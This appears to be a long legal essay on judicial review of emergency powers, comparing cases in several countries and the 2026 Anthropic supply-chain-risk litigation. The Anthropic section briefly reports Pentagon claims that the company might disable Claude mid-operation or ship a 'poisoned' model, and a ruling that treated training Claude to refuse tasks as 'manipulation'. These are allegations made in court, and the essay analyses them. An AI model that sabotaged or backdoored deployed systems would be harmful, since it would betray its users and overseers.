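During India's emergency of 1975 to 1977, the Supreme Court ruled that detainees could not file habeas corpus petitions to challenge their detention, even if officials had acted in bad faith. In June 1975, a court had found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of breaking election law and canceled her seat in parliament. Thirteen days later, her government proclaimed an emergency over "internal disturbance". It suspended the right to ask a court to protect life and liberty, and over the next 21 months it detained more than 100,000 people without trial. Nine regional high courts held that they could still free people whose detention was illegal, but the Supreme Court overruled them by 4 to 1 in *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla* (April 1976). During the argument, Justice Hans Raj Khanna asked whether a family would have any remedy if a policeman killed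 a man out of personal spite. The Attorney General answered that it would not while the emergency lasted.

Khanna dissented, and in January 1977 the government passed him over for chief justice, though he was next in seniority. Voters ended the emergency two months later by voting Gandhi out. In 1978, parliament amended the constitution so that no emergency could suspend the protection of life and liberty. The Supreme Court did not overrule *ADM Jabalpur* until 2017, 41 years after the decision, in a privacy case, *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*. Overruling *Korematsu* took 74 years. In both countries, legislators tried to repair the damage long before the courts did.

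Turkey's constitution forbids the Constitutional Court to hear challenges to emergency decrees. In 1991, the court held that it could still check whether a decree really dealt with the emergency, since otherwise a government could put any law beyond review by calling it an emergency measure. After the failed coup of July 15, 2016, the cabinet under President Erdoğan began to govern by emergency decree. The main opposition party relied on the 1991 ruling when it asked the court to annul two decrees, but on October 12, 2016, the court refused to make that check.

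The strategic account of judging would predict the caution of Turkey's Constitutional Court after the 2016 coup attempt, but so would the wording of the constitution. The judges had reason to be afraid. Within a day of the coup attempt, the authorities had suspended more than 2,700 judges and detained two members of the Constitutional Court, whom the other members dismissed in August under one of the new decrees. Over two years, the government used decrees to dismiss more than 125,000 public employees, who could at first appeal only to a commission that the government had largely appointed. When the court ruled for two jailed journalists in January 2018, trial judges refused to release them.

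### The Belmarsh detainees

Sixty-three years after *Liversidge*, the House of Lords heard another challenge to detention without trial. After September 11, Parliament had let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if it could not deport them, usually because they might face torture at home. The government detained fewer than 20 men, many of them in Belmarsh prison in London. To detain them, Britain had to opt out of the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights. A country may opt out only in war or a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires.

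On December 16, 2004, in *A v. Secretary of State for the Home Department*, eight of the nine Law Lords accepted that there was an emergency because they thought the government was better placed to judge the danger. Lord Hoffmann disagreed because he did not think that terrorists could threaten the life of the nation. He and seven of the others ruled for the detainees.

Most judges in the majority applied a proportionality test, under which a measure must serve an important purpose, be suited to that purpose, and have no less harmful alternative that would work as well. The government admitted that some British citizens posed the same threat, yet it dealt with them without detention. The foreign suspects were also free to leave if another country would take them, and two had left. It was odd to let them go abroad if they were too dangerous to be free in Britain.

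This reasoning is a good answer to Posner and Vermeule's claim that judges cannot pick out bad measures. Nobody needed secret intelligence to see that the government was treating equally dangerous people differently. The argument is limited, though, because the government could have satisfied it by locking up citizens as well. The London bombings the following July, which killed 52 people, supported the judges on one point. Three of the four bombers were born in Britain, so a law aimed at foreigners would have missed them.

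The ruling released no one, because British judges can declare an act of Parliament incompatible with human rights but cannot strike it down. The detention power was due to lapse in March 2005 unless Parliament renewed it, and ministers chose not to ask for renewal. Parliament replaced it with control orders, which applied to both citizens and foreigners and imposed curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors. By then the men had been in custody for up to 39 months. The delay was longer than in *Hamdi*, but the judges had reached the merits during the emergency and the government had given up the measure.

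### Canada's judges and "reasonable grounds"

In early 2022, truckers and others protesting COVID-19 rules blocked the streets around Canada's parliament and several crossings into the United States. On February 14, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government used the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988. The government banned some public assemblies and told banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. It ended the emergency after nine days.

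Canada's Emergencies Act makes an emergency much harder to declare than American law does. According to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act* (2026), the Act requires an urgent, critical and temporary situation that seriously endangers Canadians, is beyond the capacity or authority of a province, and cannot be dealt with effectively under any other Canadian law. The cabinet must believe on reasonable grounds that these conditions exist.

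Justice Richard Mosley of Canada's Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the conditions for declaring an emergency had not been met and that the emergency measures had violated the rights to free expression and against unreasonable searches. He acknowledged that he might have agreed with the cabinet had he taken part in its deliberations. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) unanimously upheld his ruling on January 16. It found that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe there was a national emergency, a threat to national security, or a situation that existing laws could not resolve. It noted that Parliament had deliberately written narrow definitions to prevent a repeat of the abuses under the older War Measures Act.

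Canada's judges gave "reasonable grounds" the ordinary meaning that Lord Atkin had wanted for a nearly identical phrase in 1941, when the British majority read it in a way that made it meaningless. According to *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), an Administrative Law Matters commentary on the appeal ruling, common-law courts had normally deferred automatically when reviewing declarations of emergency, so the ruling is a real departure.

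The government's reply resembles Justice Black's in *Korematsu*. Its lawyers accuse the judges of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act* (2026). The appeal court said it had judged the decision on the record the cabinet had at the time. But reasonable people did disagree about whether the government had met the threshold. A public inquiry led by the judge Paul Rouleau concluded in 2023 that it had, citing failures of policing and of coordination between governments, according to Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision*.

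The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on October 22, 2026, to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*) and cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups (Juno News, *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa's Emergencies Act appeal*). The rulings came too late to affect the protests, since Mosley ruled 23 months after the emergency ended, but they may still restrain the next cabinet. Canadian judges have discretion to decide a dispute that is already over, whereas the Fifth Circuit had to drop the Alien Enemies Act case once the detainees had gone.

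### A president removed over martial law

South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in war, armed conflict or a comparable national emergency that calls for military force. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it on the night of December 3, 2024, complaining that the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, was paralyzing the government. Soldiers entered the Assembly building, but 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution requires the president to comply with such a vote, and Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it.

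South Korea's National Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol on December 14, 2024, over his declaration of martial law. The Constitutional Court took the case that day and held 11 hearings between January 14 and February 25, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. In Asia Business Daily's English text, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, the justices accept that declaring martial law may be a highly political decision but hold that they can review it, because impeachment exists to protect the constitution from high officials. American judges treated the 2019 border emergency declaration as a political question and declined to review it.

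On April 4, 2025, South Korea's Constitutional Court voted 8 to 0 to remove President Yoon Suk Yeol from office. It held that his disputes with the legislature were not an emergency under the constitution, and that he had broken the law by sending troops to obstruct the National Assembly. I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* explains that he lost his office and its immunity immediately. Sobhan's (2025) *South Korean court upholds impeachment of Yoon Suk Yeol* reports that the country had to hold an election within 60 days.

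Four months is fast, but it was the Assembly that ended the emergency, not the judges. The Assembly would probably have failed if soldiers had kept a few dozen more members out. The judges also had an easy factual question, because millions of people had watched the night's events on television and seen that there was no war.

The criminal courts have since gone further into Yoon's motives:

- On February 19, 2026, a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He appealed five days later, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* (2026), and the appeal court is due to rule on January 26, 2027, according to UA.News' *Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* (2026).
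- On July 9, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence, DW reported, for crimes that included obstructing his arrest.
- On December 4, an appeal court sentenced him to 23 years for ordering drone flights over Pyongyang in October 2024, cutting the trial court's 30-year sentence. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) describes the charge as trying to provoke North Korea and so create a pretext for martial law. The judges called the plan highly reprehensible, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term* (2026).

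Posner and Vermeule's case for deference depends on who is better at responding to a threat, and it assumes that the executive did not create the threat. If the Korean judges in the drone case are right, Yoon tried to create one, and deferring to his account of the danger would have rewarded him for it.

### Colombia reviews every decree

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviews emergency decrees even if no one sues. Under the 1991 constitution, the president can declare an economic, social or ecological emergency for up to 30 days at a time and 90 days a year, and then issue decrees with the force of law. The president must send each decree to the court, which has to rule on whether it is constitutional.

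The judges first ask whether the events are real, whether they fit the type of emergency the president declared, and whether they were sudden and unforeseeable. They then consider whether the disruption is grave enough and whether ordinary powers would suffice.

On December 22, 2025, after Congress refused to pass his tax bill, Colombian President Gustavo Petro declared an economic emergency so that he could raise taxes by decree. Colombia's Constitutional Court suspended the declaration on January 29, 2026 (Corte Constitucional, *Comunicado 01*, 2026). *Colombia's Constitutional Court Temporarily Halts Petro's Economic Emergency* (Colombia One, 2026) cites press reports that called this the first suspension of an economic emergency. The court struck down the declaration on April 9, by a vote of 6 to 2 according to The Rio Times (2026).

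In *Sentencia C-075 de 2026*, the Corte Constitucional (2026) found that seven of the eight causes Petro had listed for the crisis were not sudden. For example, the duty to spend more on health care came from a 2008 court order, and any government that proposes a tax must expect that Congress may reject it. The court found that the eighth cause, worsening public security, belonged to a different type of emergency. One outside expert whom the court had asked for evidence calculated that the expenses Petro cited came to 2.87 percent of the budget, and another said the treasury's cash position had improved by January.

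The government argued that the eight pressures were exceptional in combination, but the judges mostly considered them one at a time. The government's objection was fair in principle, since foreseeable problems can add up to a sudden crisis, but the experts generally saw chronic problems and no sudden deterioration. The emergency was due to last only 30 days, but taxes imposed under it would have lasted longer. Colombia's Constitutional Court annulled the emergency tax decree within a week because it depended on the declaration. President Petro said his opponents wanted to "strangle" his government. The budget remained short of money.

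The court upheld most of Petro's next emergency, so dislike of him does not explain its record. He declared it in February 2026 over floods in eight departments, Colombia's main regional units. The court accepted that the rain was extreme and unexpected, and that the government could reasonably consider its ordinary powers insufficient. But *Comunicado 22* of the Corte Constitucional (2026) limited the emergency to the 181 municipalities that the disaster agency had listed as affected, plus any others that could show specific damage. The government could use it for relief and repairs but not to fix older problems, such as the finances of electricity companies.

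The court treated the next president, Abelardo de la Espriella, the same way. He declared an emergency after an earthquake on August 10, 2026, and by November the judges had upheld it, 7 to 1. Caracol Radio's *La Corte Constitucional avaló la emergencia económica por terremoto* (2026) reported that they again restricted it to damaged municipalities and barred him from using it to reform the prisons. They also barred him from using the money to cover the budget deficit, according to Blu Radio's *Corte Constitucional avala emergencia por terremoto* (2026).

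Colombia's Constitutional Court would probably have struck down President Trump's grid order of August 2026, because he had already declared an emergency over the same weakness in 2020. An American court may never consider whether such a long-standing problem counts as an emergency.

Automatic review has weaknesses too. Petro made his December declaration two days after the court began its year-end recess, which raised doubts about whether review had to wait. The court has since ruled that holidays cannot suspend review, according to Infobae's *Vacancia judicial no puede frenar revisión de decretos de emergencia* (2026). Rulings can also be slow. *Sentencia C-410 de 2025*, from the Corte Constitucional (2025), came more than five months after the decree it reviewed, which had lifted a security emergency near the Venezuelan border while extending some of its measures. The effect of a conditional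 approval also depends on officials' willingness to follow the conditions.

### A hundred countries in the pandemic

*The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020) tested Schmitt's claim that law cannot bind an executive in an emergency. It surveyed how more than 100 countries responded in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and concluded that courts, legislatures and regional governments had played important parts in constraining national executives. An early draft reported that 58 percent of the countries had relied on legislation, while 36 percent had declared a state of emergency.

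Courts in several countries limited emergency measures early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020, Kosovo's Constitutional Court annulled limits on movement because the health laws that the cabinet cited did not authorize them. In April, Israel's Supreme Court held that the security service could not go on tracking infected people's phones unless parliament began to legislate for it. The same month, a judge in Malawi stopped a lockdown at the request of activists who said the government had made no provision for the poor. The first two rulings depended on what the legislature had authorized. Issacharoff and Pildes had wondered whether such review would suit parliamentary countries, and it worked in both Kosovo and Israel.

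The survey is the broadest evidence against the idea that checks vanish in a crisis, but it measures whether other institutions took part more than how much they changed the outcome. A legislature may take part by giving up its power, as Hungary's parliament did in March 2020 when it voted to let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. *Executive Overreach and Underreach in the Pandemic*, by contrast, describes the same period as a textbook case of leaders having a chance to consolidate power when courts and parliaments are least willing to take responsibility. Even willing judges were unsure what to do. Abiri and Guidi found that courts lacked recent precedents and a coherent understanding of their role.

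Judges can also review pandemic measures more easily than wartime ones. Infection figures are mostly public, and discussing them in court doesn't help an enemy, so findings from pandemic cases are weak evidence of how courts handle detention or spying.

### Does institutional design explain the difference?

Automatic review lets a court reach the merits without a plaintiff, but Colombia's history shows that it is not enough to check the executive. From 1968, the Supreme Court automatically reviewed decrees issued under a state of siege, the emergency power of the time. But when it reviewed the declaration itself, it checked little more than whether the president and ministers had signed it, and the country spent much of the period before 1991 under a state of siege. The new constitution added time limits and a separate court, whose judges decided in 1992 that they would examine the facts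 behind a declaration.

Time limits have helped courts mainly by forcing politicians to decide whether to renew emergency powers. The Belmarsh ruling might have achieved little if the detention power had been permanent. Proportionality lets a judge reject a measure without denying the danger, as in Belmarsh. It helps less when the judge accepts the government's account of what the measure achieves, and it would have been useless in India, where detainees could not get a hearing.

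Secure tenure matters too, though British judges had it in 1941 and still deferred to the government. India's judges could not easily be dismissed, but the government controlled their promotion. Turkey's judges had fixed terms, but two of them were still arrested. However, crises do not always weaken courts. *Conflict and Courts* (Sievert and Epperly, 2019) compared democracies and found that judicial independence was more likely to change after a conflict began, rising in some countries and falling in others.

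These cases don't isolate the effect of legal design. Britain adopted a human rights law between 1941 and 2004, but it also faced a much smaller danger in 2004, and either change could explain why its judges grew bolder.

### What could the United States copy?

| Feature | Obstacle in the United States | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic review, as in Colombia | Federal courts may decide only live disputes between parties with something at stake | A law letting affected companies and states sue at once, with a deadline for judges |
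| A legislative vote that ends the emergency, as in South Korea | *INS v. Chadha* requires a measure that the president can veto | Emergencies that expire after 30 days unless Congress approves them |
| A strict definition of "emergency", as in Canada | None in the Constitution | The same |
| A general proportionality test, as in Britain | American judges apply something similar only to some rights | A law requiring that emergency measures go no further than the threat demands |
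| A court that removes the president, as in South Korea | The Constitution gives impeachment trials to the Senate | None without an amendment |

Congress could enact every substitute in the table, but the president, who has the most to lose, could veto the bill. A 30-day limit would help the most, because an emergency would then end, rather than continue, if Congress did nothing.

Prosecuting a president afterward would also be harder in the United States than in South Korea. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for acts within their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. An American president who declared a false emergency would rely on that ruling, whereas Yoon Suk Yeol's immunity did not cover insurrection even while he was in office.

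The Belmarsh argument would face a different difficulty in American courts because it depended on the idea that foreigners and citizens who pose the same danger deserve the same treatment. Judges there accept that idea for many purposes, but not usually when the government decides which foreigners to admit or remove. In *Trump v. Hawaii*, the majority required the government to give little more than a plausible reason.

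American judges could follow Canada's example without any new law where Congress has already set conditions, as it has in the Alien Enemies Act and the National Guard statute. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on "rebellion" resembles the Canadian court's reading of "national emergency". IEEPA's "unusual and extraordinary threat" is vaguer, but "unusual" is similar to the Colombian requirement that a crisis be sudden, so a judge who wanted to decide whether a fifty-year trade deficit is unusual would have a foreign model.

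## How have courts treated a national security claim against an AI company?

In 2026, two American courts reached opposite results on the Pentagon's claim that the AI company Anthropic was a national security risk. The cases arose under procurement statutes, which govern what the government buys, and involved no declared emergency. They are still the closest test of how judges treat such a claim, because officials argued that they had to act at once and that courts should trust their view of the danger.

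### Two limits on Claude

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that can analyze documents, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed work such as offensive cyber operations but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

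That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other limits but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth (the administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War) did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful military decisions.

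On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits.

Hegseth never used the Act, so no court decided whether the power to put government orders first also lets officials rewrite a company's terms of use or make engineers retrain a model to stop refusing certain tasks. Anthropic could hardly have asked a judge to settle this in February, because Hegseth had only threatened to use the Act.

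Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a risk, and that no military contractor could do business with it. He gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude. On March 3, he issued formal designations under two statutes.

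| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| When Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to a system or product | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where a company can sue | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

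Anthropic brought two cases for the reason shown in the last row. It filed both on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in Washington, according to the legal site Lawfare.

### Judge Lin's rulings in California

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. On August 27, she entered final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.

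The government's evidence was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote it three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. Anthropic answered with sworn statements that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first.

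The government did not dispute this. Its lawyers told Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a future version it had already "poisoned". Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon decides whether to install a new version.

Some evidence supported the government. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed the company had no objection. A commander might reasonably not want to depend on such a supplier. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another one, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change. But she held that section 3252 covers covert attacks by an adversary,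 and that openly refusing a contract term does not make a supplier a saboteur.

Lin also doubted that officials believed their own claim. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had talked of using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant that its product was essential. This is weaker evidence than she suggests, because a product can be essential and its supplier untrustworthy. The more the military relies on Claude, the more it has to fear from a supplier who might interfere with it. It is harder to explain why Michael emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal, when the government's lawyers later said that the risk of sabotage existed whatever the contract said.

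The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress and its own rules required. Section 3252 requires the secretary to decide that no less intrusive measure would work, and to explain to Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that there were none, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered any. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post.

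The company's constitutional claims succeeded too. Due process normally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking away its right to compete for contracts. Lin accepted that urgency can excuse this, as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before officials freeze it, but found that the government had shown none. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai before labeling it a Chinese military company.

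On free speech, the judge pointed out that Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology, and that Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for calling the company a risk. She concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticizing them. At a hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not give a yes or no answer.

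Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims outright, its argument under *Youngstown* that the president had no power to order all agencies to stop using its products. She held that Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his authority.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued against Lin's decision. He works at the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. He agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by saying "national security", but he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital AI supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it does not explain why a contractor that builds tanks should have to stop using Claude in its payroll office, as Hegseth's post required.

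### The D.C. Circuit's rulings in Washington

On April 8, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, they said the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as an urgent national security interest. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The United States was then in conflict with Iran.

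The judges compared the harm from a mistake on each side, much as Posner and Vermeule recommend, without needing to say who would probably win. They left the free speech claim for later but agreed to hear the case quickly.

At the May 19 hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson thought the Pentagon's actions were "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

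On September 25 the court upheld the designation by 2 to 1. The National Law Review summarized both opinions. Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, which was a way to "manipulate" its design and operation. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" had to imply a bad motive because Congress had listed it with sabotage and malice. Katsas answered that people often use the word without implying bad intent, and that the statute is about what a supplier does to a product, whatever the reason.

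Henderson read the phrase "or otherwise manipulate" as a catch-all at the end of a list, which normally covers only things similar to the listed items. For example, a courthouse sign banning "guns, knives and other items" doesn't ban umbrellas. So she thought the phrase covered only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a restriction officials disliked, even if the restriction was lawful and the contractor acted in good faith.

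The majority's best textual argument is that section 4713 refers to "any person", while section 3252 requires an adversary. But Henderson probably has the better reading of "manipulate". Every supplier makes choices about how its product works, so if any of those choices can count as manipulation, Congress had little reason to mention sabotage or malice. The *National Law Review* summary adds that officials could now designate a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

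The statute's other limits might prevent this. The secretary must find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But these limits depend on how closely judges check those findings, and the majority did not check Hegseth's closely. It accepted that he could make a "clean break" to avoid a slow and costly review of each system that used Claude. It also thought that ending Anthropic's contracts for the same stated reasons would have hurt the company's reputation just as much. Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban.

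Katsas rejected the constitutional claims as well. He held that a chance to object afterwards was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. Judging from the docket, the Pentagon decided Anthropic's request to reconsider about three months after the designation. Katsas also found that the Pentagon imposed the ban because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its speech. The Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years, and had kept seeking a deal after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI.

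### Did the judges apply different law or defer differently?

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because nothing suggested it would sabotage anything | Yes, because training Claude to refuse tasks was enough | Wording of the statutes |
| Did the Pentagon properly rule out milder measures? | No, it only said that it had | Yes, a clean break was reasonable | Deference |
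| Was the matter too urgent for advance notice? | No | Yes | Partly the statutes, partly deference |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, the dispute was about a contract | Partly the measures under review, partly how the judges read the evidence |

The disagreement in the first row comes from the statutes. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive and held only that section 4713 does not require one, so a judge could consistently agree with both rulings on this point.

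The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed an order to every federal agency, including ones with no role in defense, and a ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute authorized the ban. Measures so much wider than the supposed danger look like punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a designation that affected only the Pentagon's own work. Officials more plausibly adopted that designation for security reasons.

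Differences in law do not explain the rest of the disagreement. Both statutes require a finding about less intrusive measures, and the same Constitution applies in both courts. Lin wanted evidence that the Pentagon had considered alternatives, while the majority accepted a plausible reason for not using them. Officials also kept negotiating with Anthropic, which suggested to Lin that they did not really fear sabotage and to Katsas that they did not mind the company's public criticism. Lin thought the government was quietly seeking a deal while making a public example of the company.

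On urgency, the D.C. Circuit had slightly more to rely on. Section 4713 allows a shortened procedure when there is an urgent national security need, and Hegseth had formally found that there was one. But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which is a long time to keep using software from a company it treated as a possible saboteur. The Pentagon's defenders can answer that replacing Claude takes months, and that the urgent task was to avoid becoming more dependent on it.

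The judges' politics explain only some of this. Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

### What did the Pentagon do after losing?

The California case easily passes three of the four tests of a meaningful check. Lin reached the merits and ruled against the government while officials were still defending the ban. Her first ruling came only 27 days after the posts.

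Lin's effect on what the government did is harder to judge. The Pentagon appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay, and Lin wrote in August that the government had complied with her injunction for more than five months. Her orders protected Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its dealings with contractors outside Pentagon work. The company had estimated that the full set of bans would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

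Senior White House officials sought more help from Anthropic in April, when they discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cybersecurity. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model. The injunction may have made this easier, but the government might well have wanted Mythos anyway.

Lin left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers instead of taking Claude back, and the section 4713 designation stayed in force. As the National Law Review explained after the September ruling, contractors still have to keep Anthropic's products out of the defense work the order covers. When President Trump lost the tariff case, he had to turn to statutes that gave him less power. But Hegseth had invoked two statutes on the same day, so when he lost under one, he could keep using the other, which was broader.

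The D.C. Circuit also reached the merits while the ban was in force, and its ruling for the government does not by itself show that it failed as a check. Its refusal in April to suspend the designation may have mattered more than the final ruling. In early March the Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, or by about September 1. Even if the judges had ruled for Anthropic on September 25, the Pentagon might already have finished replacing Claude.

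Anthropic was also lucky to get a full hearing in California. Under section 3252, if the government limits disclosure of its decision, no federal court may review what it did "under such authority". Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around the bar. Lin did not have to rule on them, because the Pentagon put its entire record on the public docket. An official who expected to lose might keep the record secret next time, which would force a judge to decide whether Congress had created what Dyzenhaus calls a legal black hole.

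Neither case is necessarily over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive. But the court had chosen to rehear those cases, so they are weak evidence of how often it refuses.

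In California, the government's appeal of the March injunction has been on hold at both sides' request while they wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule. The *National Law Review* article reported no action since Lin made her injunction permanent, but the government normally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment, so it could have appealed as late as the end of October. If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's reading, the Pentagon will have lost under both statutes. If it declines to rehear the case, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to decide what "manipulate" means.

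## How far does the record apply to an emergency declared over an AI race?

In an AI race emergency, a government would claim emergency powers because a rival may reach decisive AI capability first. No American president had declared one by early December 2026, so predictions of how judges would respond have to rely on cases about other things. Both Anthropic rulings concerned what the government buys, but a president who feared losing an AI race could go further and take control of the companies that build the models.

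### Where US policy stands

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order declares no emergency and invokes no emergency statute, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the reach of existing law.

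Several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump the same day. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reported that they promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the work. At a December 3 meeting with officials, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and aim for a first committee meeting by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

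In October, Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February, to decide how the government should handle AI. The group discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, one of its leaders, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic and will build the system through which AI companies report hacks and other incidents to the government.

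Trump's grid emergency of August 2026 mentions AI's demand for electricity, but it concerns foreign equipment. On December 2, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency" (The New Republic, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*), but only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders also wants to pause advanced AI, whereas a president who declared an emergency over an AI race would probably want to speed it up.

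Meanwhile, the administration is using the Defense Production Act, which does not require an emergency declaration. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes funding for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, criticizes presidents of both parties for turning a wartime law into a general tool for managing the economy.

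### Why a race might lead to state control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build AI more capable than people. He thought no startup could protect such a system from Chinese spies or be trusted to command it. He imagined the companies agreeing to work with the government, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than being literally nationalized.

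*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, comes closer to describing a legal dispute. In it, officials make plans to use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from lagging companies and give them to the leading one.

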